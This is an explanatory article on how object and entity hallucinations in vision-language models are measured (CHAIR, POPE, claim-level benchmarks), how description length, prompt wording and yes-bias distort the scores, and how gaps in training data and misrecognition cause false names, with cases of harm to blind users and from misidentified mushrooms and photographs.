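# Object and entity hallucination in vision-language models: how it is measured and how gaps in training data cause it

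## What object and entity hallucination are

A vision-language model is an AI system that takes images and text as input and answers in text. People use them to describe photographs, read packaging, identify plants and check where a news picture came from. The answers are usually fluent, but some are false, and researchers call the false ones hallucinations. Two kinds of hallucination concern what is in the picture. An object hallucination is a statement that a kind of object is in the image when it is not. An entity hallucination is a statement that names a specific landmark, person, product or species that does not match what the image shows.

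*Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) gives an early example of an object hallucination. Neural Baby Talk, a competitive captioning system at the time, described a woman on the phone as sitting on a bench, but the photograph has no bench in it. *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of an entity hallucination. A newer model identified Mukden Palace, in the Chinese city of Shenyang, as the more famous Forbidden City in Beijing. Both mistakes are reasonable guesses, since people do make phone calls on benches and the two palaces look alike, so a reader who has only the text has little reason to doubt either one.

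### How a picture becomes words

Most current vision-language models have three parts. An image encoder divides the picture into small patches and turns each into a vector, a list of numbers that summarises what the patch looks like. A connector converts those vectors into the format that a language model uses for words. The language model then receives the picture and the question as one sequence and writes its answer one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, each time picking a likely continuation of everything before it. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL models have this design. Their connector compresses each two-by-two block of vectors into a single token (Qwen Team, 2025, *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*), so the language model works from a compressed summary rather than the pixels.

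Developers normally start with a separately trained encoder and language model, then teach them to work together using image-text pairs, such as captioned photographs. This stage is called pretraining. The Qwen3-VL team first adjusted only the connector between them, on about 67 billion tokens of captions, visual knowledge and text in images, and then trained all three parts on roughly two trillion more. The next stage is instruction tuning, in which developers train the model on requests paired with good answers so that it responds to a user's question instead of just captioning the picture. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview of vision-language models, gives instruction following and safety as the aims of this stage.

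A false object or name can arise at any of these points. The encoder may lose a detail that matters, such as the small print on a jar or the wing pattern that separates two moths. The language model may add something that isn't in the picture, because its next word depends on the preceding words as well as on the image. After "talking on a cell phone while sitting on a", the word "bench" is a reasonable guess even without the picture. Instruction tuning can make hallucination worse if nearly all its examples give a definite answer rather than "I don't know". Pretraining limits which names a model can get right, because the model is unlikely to name a building correctly if the training pairs never put the building and its name together.

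A coverage gap is something so rare in the training data, or absent from it, that the model could not learn it well. Coverage gaps are normal for names. The Qwen Team describes real-world entities as long-tailed, with a few prominent ones (head entities) that appear often and are well annotated, and a majority that are rare (long-tail entities). When the team built its collection of entity images, it included obscure entities but sampled prominent ones more heavily. The model therefore gets a strong training signal for famous entities and a weak one for most others. For ordinary captions, the team also looked for sparsely covered areas of the data and added material there.

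### Errors that look similar

Several other mistakes turn up in the same answers and need separate counting.

| Error | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Object hallucination | The answer mentions a kind of object that is not in the image | A bench in a photograph with no bench |
| Entity hallucination | The answer gives a specific name that is wrong for what the image shows | "Forbidden City" for Mukden Palace |
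| Wrong attribute | The object is there, but a property of it is wrong | "Red dress" for a blue dress |
| Wrong relation | The objects are there, but their arrangement is wrong | A cup on the left instead of the right |
| Omission | The answer leaves out something that is there | "Beans", with no mention of which beans |
| Wrong fact | The model recognises the entity, but a fact about it is wrong | A Pale Tussock Moth, native to Europe and Asia, placed in North America |

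The errors an evaluator finds depend on which rows of this table the test covers. *ZINA* (2025), a paper on detecting and correcting errors in image descriptions, classified the errors in descriptions by OpenAI's GPT-4o. About 30% concerned objects, 35% attributes and 8% relations. For the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL, an earlier Alibaba model, the object share was 40%. A test for invented objects alone would have missed most of the errors in either model's descriptions.

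Researchers also draw the boundaries between types of hallucination differently. If a model mistakes a cat for a dog, *ZINA* and *HalluScope* (2026) count an object error, whereas *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) counts an attribute error, treating the animal's category as the attribute. By the definition above, it is an object hallucination because the answer puts a dog in a picture that has none. Two papers could therefore report different rates of "object hallucination" for identical answers.

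Many wrong facts about things in pictures come from misrecognising the thing, not from missing factual knowledge. In *Find the Clue, Not the Scene*, Min, Kim and colleagues (2026) put 1,257 questions to four recent models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Each question asked for a fact about something that only the picture identified. A language model that read the reasoning attributed, on average, 76.3% of the wrong answers to misrecognising the entity. When the researchers replaced the picture with the entity's name, the models got 84.9% of those questions right.

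### Where seeing and knowing overlap

One common scheme divides hallucinations by what they contradict. *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2025) uses "faithfulness" for conflicts with the image and "factuality" for conflicts with established world knowledge. Describing apples as peaches is a faithfulness error, while identifying the Louvre as the Egyptian pyramids is a factuality error.

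This works well enough for the bench, where anyone can check by looking, but it works badly for a species. To name a moth correctly, a model must detect the markings on the moth's wings and have learned which species has them. A failure at either step produces the same kind of wrong name, so an evaluator needs a further test to tell whether the error was one of perception or knowledge.

Min and colleagues tested whether visual clues help a model name an entity it has already learned. In their example, a model shown an aerial photograph of Syracuse University described red-brick buildings, lawns and a large white domed stadium, and wrongly answered the University of Northern Iowa. When it identified the stadium as the Carrier Dome, it answered correctly. The researchers then collected questions that a model had answered correctly in some of eight attempts but not all, which shows that it had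 learned the name. They inserted either a distinctive visual clue or a general description of the picture into a failed line of reasoning. Compared with inserting nothing, the clue raised accuracy by 13.3 percentage points and the description by 2.1.

So a wrong name does not prove a coverage gap, because the model may have learned the right one and failed to retrieve it. However, the researchers chose entities that the models could already recognise some of the time, so the experiment does not show what happens with long-tail entities that a model never learned. For those, no clue in the picture would bring up the name.

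### Ground truth, precision and recall

To count errors, an evaluator needs ground truth, which is the set of correct labels to compare an answer with. For a caption, these labels might list the objects in the image, and for a landmark, they would give its name. Precision and recall measure different kinds of error. Precision is the share of the things mentioned that are in the image, and recall is the share of the things in the image that the answer mentions.

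Suppose the labels for the telephone photograph list a woman, a phone, a handbag and a car. The caption with the bench mentions three objects, two of them correctly, so its precision is 2/3. It covers two of the four labelled objects, so its recall is 2/4. TopDown, a second system that Rohrbach and colleagues tried, produced a caption with only the woman and the phone, which has a precision of 2/2 and the same recall of 2/4. The caption "a woman" would also have perfect precision, with a recall of 1/4.

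CHAIR is a widely used hallucination score for captions. One of its two versions is one minus precision, which is 0.33 for the bench caption. A model can improve that score by mentioning fewer objects, so *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) reports recall alongside CHAIR. The same trade-off applies to names. A model that declines to identify nine landmarks and gets the tenth right has perfect precision but a recall of 1/10. Whether precision or recall matters more depends on the user. Rohrbach and colleagues cite earlier research in which some visually impaired people preferred captions that covered more and others preferred captions that were correct.

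### Who is harmed

Blind and low-vision people rely on image descriptions in daily life and often cannot check them against the picture. In *It's trained by non-disabled people*, Garg, Morgan and colleagues (2025) surveyed 86 of them in the United States about using AI to identify products. One respondent's tool described canned pears as canned peaches, in a household where the husband is very allergic to peaches. Another respondent got medicine names completely different from those on the packet. More than half rarely or never checked such descriptions with a sighted person. The most frequent complaint, however, was about accurate captions that left out the brand, the variety or the ingredients.

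The same researchers tested four models on 1,859 product photographs that blind people had taken. The best, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, was accurate on 98% of the clear photographs and on 75% of those with flaws such as blur, bad framing or rotation, even though people could still make out the products. Newer models may do better, but an error rate measured on clean photographs can badly understate the rate that blind users encounter.

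Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, followed 20 blind and low-vision people for two weeks as they used an app built on GPT-4o. The researchers defined hallucination as any information without matching visual evidence, and 91.8% of the app's first descriptions contained none. The app did worse on follow-up questions, answering 22.2% incorrectly and declining to answer another 10.8%. When one participant asked whether a piece of cheese had blue mould on it, the app answered no, but a friend standing nearby could see the mould. Participants still rated the app's trustworthiness at 3.76 out of 5 on average.

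People can be injured when a model names the wrong species. In a case that became public in June 2026, a user of the Chinese chatbot Doubao photographed mushrooms from a housing estate and was told they were shaggy manes, an edible species. The reply also included a warning about a highly poisonous look-alike and strong advice against eating wild mushrooms, according to a company executive quoted by the newspaper 科技日报 (Science and Technology Daily) in *“经AI认证为无毒”，一人吃完野蘑菇进了ICU* (2026). The OECD's *AI Misidentification of Mushroom Leads to User Poisoning in China* (2026) records that the user ate them anyway and suffered acute kidney failure. The newspaper also describes a man in the city of Zhuji who ate wild mushrooms after an AI tool classed them as non-toxic. He ended up in intensive care and later recovered. According to a medical review, *Amatoxin Intoxication and Wild Mushroom Poisoning*,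 mushroom-recognition apps are too inaccurate to use safely.

False names also affect people who never used the model. On August 2, 2025, a photographer for the news agency AFP took a picture of Mariam Dawwas, a severely underfed nine-year-old, in Gaza City. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, identified her as Amal Hussain, a Yemeni child, and dated the picture to 2018. Orsini and Mahieddine (2025) report in *Grok, is that Gaza?* that the answer spread widely and that a French lawmaker who had posted the photograph was accused of disinformation. Le Chat, a chatbot from the French company Mistral, also placed the picture in Yemen. The photograph was only days old, so neither model could have learned it in training, however much data it was trained on.

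Full Fact's *Grok wrongly claims footage of Glasgow fire shows blaze in Tel Aviv* (2026) describes a similar but less clear case from March 2026, in which Grok placed a video in the wrong country. The post containing the video already had a caption with the false location, so the error may have come from the text rather than the picture.

### The order of work

A wrong answer can have many causes, so it helps to investigate in a fixed order. The first step is to measure the hallucination rate. An evaluator can count invented objects in descriptions, as CHAIR does, ask yes-or-no questions about present and absent objects, as the POPE test does, or ask the model for names. The second step is to check the measurement, since incomplete labels or a different definition of "object" can change the rate even if the model stays the same.

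It is worth looking for the cause only after that. Vo and colleagues check one at a time whether the model recognises the entity, whether a degraded image interfered, and whether the model answers correctly once the question includes the entity's name. Testing a remedy comes last, because each remedy addresses particular causes. A sharper photograph can make a blurred label readable, but it will not help the model identify a palace it never learned.

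## Counting invented objects in image descriptions

The most direct way to measure object hallucination is to have a model describe labelled pictures and count the objects it mentions that are not in them. Rohrbach and colleagues standardized this procedure in 2018 as CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance). Researchers still use it in 2026, especially to test methods for reducing hallucination. But the score depends so heavily on description length that two published scores are often not comparable, even for the same model.

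### How CHAIR works

CHAIR requires pictures whose contents people have already labelled. Rohrbach and colleagues used COCO, a Microsoft collection of everyday photographs. Each photograph comes with outlines around objects of 80 kinds, such as people, dogs, benches and dining tables, and with captions that people wrote for it. The procedure has five steps:

1. Split the model's caption into words and turn plurals into singulars.
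2. Look up each word in a list of synonyms and replace it with the matching COCO object, so that "player" becomes "person". Ignore words that match none of the 80 objects.
3. Treat two-word names as units, so that "hot dog" does not also count as a dog.
4. List the objects that are really in the picture, by combining the outlined objects with any COCO objects that people named in their captions.
5. Mark an object in the model's caption as hallucinated if it is not on that list.

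Step 4 needs both sources because each misses some objects. The COCO outlines cover dining tables but not coffee tables or side tables, while people writing captions call all of them "table", so a model checked only against the outlines could lose marks for correctly mentioning a coffee table. People writing captions rarely mention everything in view, so a model checked only against captions could lose marks for mentioning a real cup in the background. Rohrbach and colleagues found that using either source alone raised the measured hallucination rate.

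CHAIR has two versions, which papers usually write as CHAIRi (for "instance") and CHAIRs (for "sentence"):

- Per-object rate (CHAIRi) = hallucinated objects ÷ all objects mentioned
- Per-caption rate (CHAIRs) = captions with at least one hallucinated object ÷ all captions

For the caption about the woman on the phone, the per-object rate is 0.33, because one of the three objects it mentions is not in the image. The per-caption rate is 1/1, because the only caption contains an error.

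The two rates also differ over larger sets. Suppose a model writes three captions that mention 3, 6 and 2 objects, of which 1, 1 and 0 are false. The per-object rate is 2/11, or 18%, and the per-caption rate is 2/3, or 67%. A paper that gives "the CHAIR score" without naming the version could mean either number. The per-caption rate counts a caption with one false object among six the same as a caption with one among three.

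CHAIR ignores everything outside the 80 kinds of object, so it doesn't count an invented lamp as an error. It also doesn't check names, so it cannot measure entity hallucination. A caption whose only error is calling Mukden Palace the Forbidden City gets a perfect score.

### Scores in 2018 and 2026

In 2018, between 7.4% and 17.7% of captions contained a hallucinated object, depending on the captioning system. The share of mentioned objects that were hallucinated ranged from 5.4% to 12.9%. The systems typically wrote one short sentence per picture.

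Current models describe images in paragraphs. *HIME* (Akl, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) proposed reducing hallucination by editing a model's weights, and measured several unedited models for comparison. One of these was Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model from Alibaba. It invented at least one object in 8.4% of its descriptions, and 4.6% of the objects it mentioned were invented. It appears to do about as well as the best system of 2018 while writing longer descriptions.

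That score came from a test that stopped every description after 64 tokens. Three months later, *Finding the Correct Visual Evidence Without Forgetting* (2026) reported a per-caption rate of 51.6% for the same model, using the same instruction ("Please describe this image in detail.") but a limit of 512 tokens.

| Model | Per caption, 64-token limit | Per caption, 512-token limit | Per object, 64-token limit | Per object, 512-token limit |
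|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 20.8% | 20.8% | 5.4% | 7.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 8.4% | 51.6% | 4.6% | 9.8% |

Qwen3-VL appears to hallucinate less than half as often as Qwen2-VL in the short test, but more than twice as often in the long test. The main reason is probably that Qwen3-VL writes far more when the length limit allows it. Its average length in the long test was 317, against 87 for Qwen2-VL. The two papers drew different random samples of COCO pictures and used different decoding settings (the rules for picking each next word), so the length limit may not explain the whole difference.

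The long test also included LLaVA-1.5, a 2023 model that researchers still use as a baseline. Its per-caption rate was 48.6%, close to Qwen3-VL's, but its descriptions were about a quarter as long, and 13.5% of the objects they mentioned were not in the image. Qwen3-VL is therefore more accurate per object, and its per-caption rate is high because it mentions so many objects. All of these are small open models with around 7 to 9 billion parameters, so their scores are weak evidence of how the strongest commercial models of 2026 would perform.

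### How length and wording change the score

A small change in the wording of a prompt can greatly change the measured hallucination rate. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) tested five models with two instructions that mean nearly the same thing: "Generate a short caption of the image" and "Provide a brief description of the given image". Switching from the first to the second lengthened the average caption from LLaVA (the predecessor of LLaVA-1.5) from 64 to 91 words. It also raised LLaVA's per-caption hallucination rate from 32.7% to 62.7% and its per-object rate from 10.5% to 18.8%.

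MiniGPT-4's captions grew from 25 words with the first instruction to 116 with the second, and its per-caption rate rose from 9.5% to 31.5%. InstructBLIP wrote about eight words with either instruction, and its rate stayed below 4%. That was the best score in the comparison, but such short captions give a model little opportunity to be wrong. The wording also changed the order of LLaVA and MultiModal-GPT, with LLaVA's per-object rate slightly lower under the first instruction and slightly higher under the second.

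Much of the rise in the per-caption rate occurs because longer captions mention more objects. If each object a model mentions has an independent 5% chance of being false, a caption with five objects has a 23% chance of containing at least one error. A caption with twenty objects has a 64% chance, even though the model's accuracy per object is the same.

The per-object rate also rises with length, partly because false objects tend to come late in a description. *Not Every Mention Is a Claim* (Hsu, Kirtane and Huang, 2026) compared the positions of false and correct objects in captions from five models. In LLaVA-1.5's captions, a randomly chosen false object came later than a randomly chosen correct one about 81% of the time. For the four newer models, the figure was 67% to 72%. A short length limit therefore cuts off the part of the description where most of the errors would have been.

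The same pattern appears when only the token limit changes. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrast Where It Matters*, ran five recent models on 500 COCO pictures with limits of 64 and 128 tokens.

| Model | Per-caption rate, 64 → 128 tokens | Recall, 64 → 128 tokens | Average length, 64 → 128 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-9B | 16.2% → 31.8% | 48.4% → 64.2% | 53 → 103 |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 17.0% → 30.4% | 48.6% → 60.3% | 61 → 109 |
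| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 17.2% → 31.2% | 42.0% → 56.8% | 60 → 120 |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 19.0% → 26.0% | 54.7% → 58.3% | 57 → 85 |
| DeepSeek-VL2-Small | 20.4% → 33.6% | 50.8% → 61.4% | 59 → 104 |

InternVL3 has the lowest rate at 64 tokens and the second highest at 128. Kimi-VL moves from second highest to lowest, probably in part because it often stops before the 128-token limit.

Decoding settings also affect the rate. In this experiment, the models picked each word at random in proportion to its probability, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B had a per-caption rate of 31.2%. In *Finding the Correct Visual Evidence Without Forgetting*, the same model always picked the most probable word and had a rate of 24.6%, although its descriptions were longer. Rohrbach and colleagues saw a similar effect in 2018. When one of their systems considered five candidate sentences at a time instead of one, its per-caption rate rose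 from 10.8% to 12.2%, but for most of the others, considering more candidates lowered the rate.

### Why recall and length belong next to the score

A developer can improve a CHAIR score by making a model say less. *Reducing Object Hallucination in LVLMs via Emphasizing Image-negative Tokens* (2026) tests EOS, a fine-tuning method that leads to shorter answers. On LLaVA-1.5, EOS reduced the per-caption hallucination rate from about 50% to 41%. But average length also fell from about 100 to 83, and recall fell from about 78% to 75%, so some of the improvement came from leaving things out.

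The method that Li, Wang and colleagues proposed steers the model towards the relevant part of the picture while it writes. For DeepSeek-VL2-Small at 128 tokens, the per-caption rate fell from 33.6% to 28.4% while recall rose from 61.4% to 64.8%. The captions also got slightly longer, so shorter descriptions cannot explain the improvement. The weight editing in *HIME* reduced Qwen3-VL's per-caption rate from 8.4% to 6.0%, but this result is harder to judge because Akl and colleagues give neither recall nor length beside those scores. They do give BLEU, which measures how closely the wording matches human captions, and it got worse.

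*ReWEIGH the Evidence* (2026) is a good model for reporting. It specifies the exact instruction, the 512-token limit, the random seed used to choose the pictures and the sources of ground truth. It gives both versions of CHAIR, the average number of words, and recall, which it calculates by adding up the objects found across all pictures and dividing by the objects present. It also combines precision (one minus the per-object rate) and recall into a single number called F1, their harmonic mean:

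F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 can reverse the ranking given by the per-caption rate. At 64 tokens, Qwen2.5-VL-7B has a precision of 93.2% and a recall of 42.0%, for an F1 of 58%. At 128 tokens, its precision drops slightly to 91.4% but its recall rises to 56.8%, which raises F1 to 70%, even though the per-caption rate nearly doubles. F1 has its own bias, since it weights precision and recall equally even when the user cares more about one of them.

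AMBER, a 2023 benchmark, measures both hallucination and coverage. It uses its own annotated pictures and does not need a language model to mark the answers. According to *Revealing and Enhancing Core Visual Regions* (2026), its scores include a CHAIR-style rate, an overall hallucination rate and coverage, which is the share of annotated content that a description mentions. A cautious eight-word description will do well on the first two and badly on coverage.

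### Objects outside the list

Several later measures replace CHAIR's fixed list and matching rules. Li, Du and colleagues had pointed out that those rules, written for older captioning systems, can misclassify objects in the more varied text of newer models. Their POPE test avoids analysing descriptions by asking the model about objects directly.

OpenCHAIR and ALOHa, both from 2024, also check descriptions but are not limited to 80 objects. ALOHa uses a language model to list every visible object in the caption, along with any adjectives. It then compares each object with the reference objects using embeddings (lists of numbers that are similar for words with similar meanings). This lets ALOHa count an invented lamp, which is not one of the 80 objects, and match "sofa" to "couch" without a list of synonyms. ALOHa also instructs the language model to leave out things such as light, sound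 and emotions, and to write "(possibly)" after objects the caption describes as uncertain.

THRONE, also from 2024, keeps a fixed set of objects but uses language models to find them in the text. For each object, three models each answer three versions of a question about whether the description implies that the object is in the picture, which makes nine votes. By default, THRONE counts an object as mentioned if all nine votes are yes, counts it as not mentioned if all nine are no, and leaves it out of the score if the votes are split.

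### Mentions that are not claims

CHAIR assumes that naming an object means claiming it is in the image, but people and models often name objects without making that claim. Hsu and colleagues call these mentions non-assertive and divide them into four types.

| Type | Example | What the words do |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | "a bench for people to sit on" | Explain what the bench is for |
| Depiction | "a poster of a horse" | Describe a picture of a horse, not a horse |
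| Negation | "no people are visible" | Deny that the object is there |
| Hedge | "possibly a remote control" | Offer a guess and mark it as one |

CHAIR can count accurate descriptions as hallucinations. In a photograph without people, "a bench for people to sit on" is a good description of a bench, but CHAIR counts "people" as a hallucination because the image's labels include no person. It can make the same error with "No people are visible".

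To find out how often this happens, the researchers collected 25,497 object mentions from captions that LLaVA-1.5 and four newer models wrote for COCO images. GPT-4o read each caption without the image and decided whether it claimed that the object was there. The researchers then used COCO's object outlines to check whether it was. Two people independently labelled a sample of 250 mentions and agreed with GPT-4o about 91% of the time on average.

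Non-assertive mentions made up 1.3% of LLaVA-1.5's mentions and 4.2% to 5.0% of the newer models'. CHAIR counted about half of them as hallucinations. These mentions accounted for only about 2% of the objects that CHAIR counted as hallucinated on LLaVA-1.5, because 28.2% of that model's object claims were false. They accounted for 28% to 37% on the newer models, where only 5.7% to 8.9% of claims were false.

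Out of 1,000 objects that Qwen2.5-VL-7B mentions, about 50 are non-assertive mentions and about 63 are false claims. CHAIR marks about 25 of the non-assertive mentions and 43 of the false claims as hallucinated, so more than a third of the 68 mentions it marks are not claims.

Some of the 20 claims that CHAIR accepts but Hsu and colleagues counted as false may describe real objects. CHAIR accepts an object if people named it in their captions, while Hsu and colleagues relied on the outlines alone, which miss some objects. If all 20 objects are real, the true number of false claims is 43 and CHAIR overstates it by more than half. If none are, CHAIR's total is nearly right, but only because two errors cancel out.

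A developer could improve a newer model's CHAIR score by training it to hedge less or to stop mentioning what is absent, without removing any false claims. That would make the descriptions worse for a blind user, who may well want to know that a street has no cars or that part of the description is a guess.

Using a language model to read the caption solves part of the problem. With a majority vote, THRONE wrongly counted at most 14% of negations as hallucinations, while CHAIR counted between 30% and 68%. But THRONE did worse on depictions, counting 58% to 66% of them, compared with 36% to 52% for CHAIR. It also counted more than half of the hedges. The problem seems to be the question the language model is asked, because "a poster of a horse" does in some sense imply a horse. A better question would be whether the caption asserts that a horse is present.

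Software that flags hallucinations as a model writes has the same weakness. Hsu and colleagues tested twelve such detectors, each set to wrongly flag 10% of correct claims. Detectors trained on labelled examples flagged 56% of non-assertive mentions on average, and those that need no training flagged 31%. Adding about 100 non-assertive examples to the training data lowered the trained detectors' rate to 4–6% on LLaVA-1.5. On the newer models, the detectors needed five to ten times as much data for a similar result, and they then caught fewer real hallucinations.

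Hedges are the most debatable type because a reader might treat "possibly a remote control" as a weak claim that deserves some penalty when there is no remote control. The researchers reran the detector tests with hedges counted as claims, and the detectors still flagged many of the other non-assertive mentions. An evaluator can choose either convention but has to apply it to every model compared, since some models hedge much more than others.

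### Checking whole statements

The measures described so far cover only objects, so they miss wrong attributes and relations. FaithScore addresses this by splitting an answer into atomic claims, or statements too small to divide further, and checking each one. "Two brown dogs sleep on a sofa" becomes separate claims about the number of dogs, their colour, what they are doing and where.

CapMAS, a 2025 benchmark, works similarly. A language model splits a description into claims, and a judge model (a model that grades another model's answers) checks each claim against the picture. The factuality score is the share of claims judged true. To measure coverage, the judge answers questions about the picture using only the description, and must reply "I don't know" if the description does not contain the answer.

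Results in *Finding the Correct Visual Evidence Without Forgetting* suggest that a large improvement on CHAIR may not carry over to these broader scores. VHR, an earlier method that strengthens the parts of a model most responsive to the picture, lowered LLaVA-1.5's per-caption CHAIR rate from 48.6% to 34.5% with almost no change in caption length. On CapMAS, the model's factuality score barely changed, from 62.8 to 62.5, while its coverage fell from 33.3 to 25.8. The two results don't directly contradict each other, because CapMAS used different pictures and longer descriptions.

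A judge can also be wrong because it has too little information about the picture. *Trust but Verify* (Prabhu, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a photograph of four labradoodle puppies. When asked how many puppies there are, a model answers that there are four labradoodle puppies. The judge has only a short caption that mentions four puppies but not their breed, so it gives the answer 1 out of 5, penalizing the model for a correct detail.

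The PROVE benchmark starts from much fuller information, using about 5,000 pictures with human-written captions that average 136 words. A language model turns each caption into a scene graph, a structured list of the objects in a scene, their properties and the relations between them. The graphs average about 41 entries. The language model then writes 10 to 15 question-answer pairs for each picture, and a short program for each pair that looks up the answer in the graph.

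The researchers discarded a question if the program crashed or returned a different answer, which removed 28% of the pairs. They dropped about half of the rest for problems such as ambiguous wording or an answer that the picture did not support. That left 10,600 questions, including "What color are the planes on the concrete?" and a request to describe the condition of some cargo carts.

PROVE turns the model's answer into a scene graph as well and calculates two scores. Helpfulness is recall, the share of the correct answer that the model's answer contains, excluding anything already given in the question. Truthfulness is precision, the share of the model's answer that either the full caption or the picture supports. The labradoodle answer gets 100% on both.

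Prabhu and colleagues found that models that gave more helpful answers often hallucinated more, while more truthful models tended to give less information. Much of the recent progress in training had made models more helpful without necessarily making them more truthful. This is the same trade-off as between CHAIR and recall, but here it appears in answers to specific questions as well as in open descriptions. A language model still has to turn each answer into a graph, which can introduce errors into the marking, but each mark is easier to trace than a judge's overall score of 1 out of 5.

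### Finding the false words

An error rate shows how often a model is wrong, but someone correcting a 200-word description needs to know which words are wrong. *DetailVerifyBench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests the ability to locate these errors, using 1,000 images, 200 in each of five categories. Google's Gemini-3-Pro described each image in detail. Annotators then corrected only the factual errors, so comparing the two versions shows which words were false.

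The results also include an error rate for a strong recent model on images very different from COCO's. The last column below shows the average number of words per false passage in each category.

| Kind of image | Descriptions with an error | Average length in words | Words per false passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nature photographs | 26% | 148 | 429 |
| Charts | 41% | 197 | 205 |
| Screenshots of software | 68% | 196 | 143 |
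| Film frames | 88% | 214 | 70 |
| Film posters | 90% | 257 | 89 |

A poster description was more than three times as likely to contain an error as a description of a nature photograph. Length explains some of that difference but, as the last column shows, not most of it. Length also affects the order at the bottom of the table, where posters have the most descriptions with an error but film frames have more errors per word.

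Wrong positions were the most common error in film frames and posters, while misread text was the most common in screenshots and charts. Many of these errors would not count as object hallucinations, so the percentages are not comparable with CHAIR scores. They still suggest that a model that does well on everyday photographs may not do well on posters or software screens.

Wang and colleagues then asked other models to copy each description and mark the false words. They scored the results with word-level F1, where 1 is perfect. The best model, the largest version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5, reached 0.13. Gemini-3-Pro reached 0.10 on descriptions it had written itself.

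The models were far better at finding errors that the researchers had planted than real ones. One language model planted the errors by altering details in a corrected description, and a second tried to spot the changes without seeing the image. The researchers kept only the changes that the second model missed, so that finding them would require looking at the image. Gemini-3.1-Pro had an F1 of 0.66 on the planted errors and 0.12 on the real ones. Tests that rely on planted errors can therefore make a checker look several times better than it is at catching the mistakes that models actually make. The models date from early 2026, and newer ones may do better.

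## Asking about objects directly

Scoring a description with CHAIR or its successors requires working out what the description claims. It is simpler to ask the model "Is there a chair in the image?" and compare its answer with the labels. In 2023, Li, Du and colleagues turned this idea into a test called POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), which is still popular. Recent models do well on POPE, but they do much worse when researchers choose misleading objects or pictures. A good score on yes-or-no questions also doesn't guarantee accurate descriptions.

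### How POPE works

Li, Du and colleagues picked 500 COCO photographs, each with more than three labelled objects, and wrote six questions about each photograph, three about objects in it and three about objects not in it. The correct answer is therefore yes for exactly half of the 3,000 questions.

How hard the test is depends on which absent objects the questions mention. POPE has three settings:

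- **Random:** any objects that are not in the picture.
- **Popular:** the most frequent objects in the whole dataset that are not in this picture.
- **Adversarial:** the objects that most often appear alongside the ones in the picture, but are missing here.

For a photograph of a keyboard and a laptop, a random question might be about a giraffe, a popular one about a person, and an adversarial one about a computer mouse. The researchers added the two harder settings because they had found that models tend to invent common objects and objects that often appear with those in the image.

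The choice of absent objects greatly affects a model's POPE score, so the score is hard to interpret without knowing the setting. InstructBLIP, the best of the five models tested, was 88.7% accurate in the random setting, 81.4% in the popular setting and 74.4% in the adversarial setting. It recognised about 94% of the present objects in each setting, so nearly all of the drop came from questions about absent objects. It wrongly answered "yes" to 16% of those questions in the random setting, 31% in the popular setting and 45% in the adversarial setting.

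POPE scores also depend on the source of the object labels. The test can run on unlabelled photographs if a segmentation program lists the objects first. When the researchers tried this on COCO, MiniGPT-4's adversarial F1 fell from 71.4% to 62.7%, which they attributed to the program's finer-grained labels.

### Why the yes-rate matters

Li, Du and colleagues used F1, which combines precision and recall, as their main score. LLaVA's F1 in the random setting was 68.7%, which looks mediocre but not hopeless. Working backwards from the published percentages gives the number of answers of each kind:

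| LLaVA's answer | Object present | Object absent |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 1,497 | 1,364 |
| No | 3 | 136 |

LLaVA answered "yes" for 91% of the absent objects. Its accuracy was 1,633 out of 3,000, or 54.4%, barely better than random guessing. Its F1 score is higher because F1 doesn't count correct "no" answers, which LLaVA rarely gave.

A program that never looks at the picture and always answers yes would have a recall of 100% and a precision of 50%. Its F1 would be

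2 × 0.5 × 1 ÷ (0.5 + 1) = 66.7%

LLaVA scored two points higher than the program that always answers yes. MultiModal-GPT, another model in the comparison, behaved almost identically to that program, answering yes to 2,999 of the 3,000 questions.

The yes-rate, the share of questions that a model answers with yes, exposes this behaviour. It should be near 50% on POPE, and LLaVA's was 95.4%. But a model that answers at random also has a yes-rate of 50%, so the yes-rate is not enough by itself. The most direct measure of object hallucination is the false-yes rate, the share of absent objects that the model says are present. Readers can calculate it for any test with equal numbers of present and absent objects:

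False-yes rate = yes-rate + 50% − accuracy

For LLaVA, this is 95.4% + 50% − 54.4% = 91%.

Some newer papers use macro F1, the average of the F1 for "yes" answers and the F1 for "no" answers. A program that always says yes gets 66.7% on the first and zero on the second, so its macro F1 is 33.3%. Two papers that both report "F1 on POPE" may therefore be using different metrics.

LLaVA's high yes-rate also weakens one of the original arguments for POPE, that its scores depend less on wording than CHAIR's do. Li, Du and colleagues showed that LLaVA's F1 stayed between 66.7% and 68.7% across four wordings of the question, whereas its CHAIR score changed a lot when they reworded the request for a description. But a model that says yes to almost everything will have an F1 near 66.7% however the question is worded, so LLaVA was a poor choice for testing stability.

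Later evidence on wording is mixed. In *DASH*, Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) tested eleven wordings on pictures chosen because they trigger false yes answers. Two versions of LLaVA-NeXT, a later LLaVA model, answered yes about 80% of the time, and the rate varied little between wordings. PaliGemma, an open model from Google, averaged 72%, but only 31% for "Is [object] in the image?", which resembles a question from its training. Training on a particular wording can apparently improve a model's score without making it equally reliable when users phrase the question differently.

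### Recent scores, and objects in unexpected places

*ORIC* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2025) reports the newest broad set of POPE scores, for comparison with its own, harder test. The ORIC test also uses yes-or-no questions about COCO photographs, but it targets objects that do not fit their surroundings. GPT-5 missed a train in an office in one example, and in another it reported a sports ball on a baseball field that had none.

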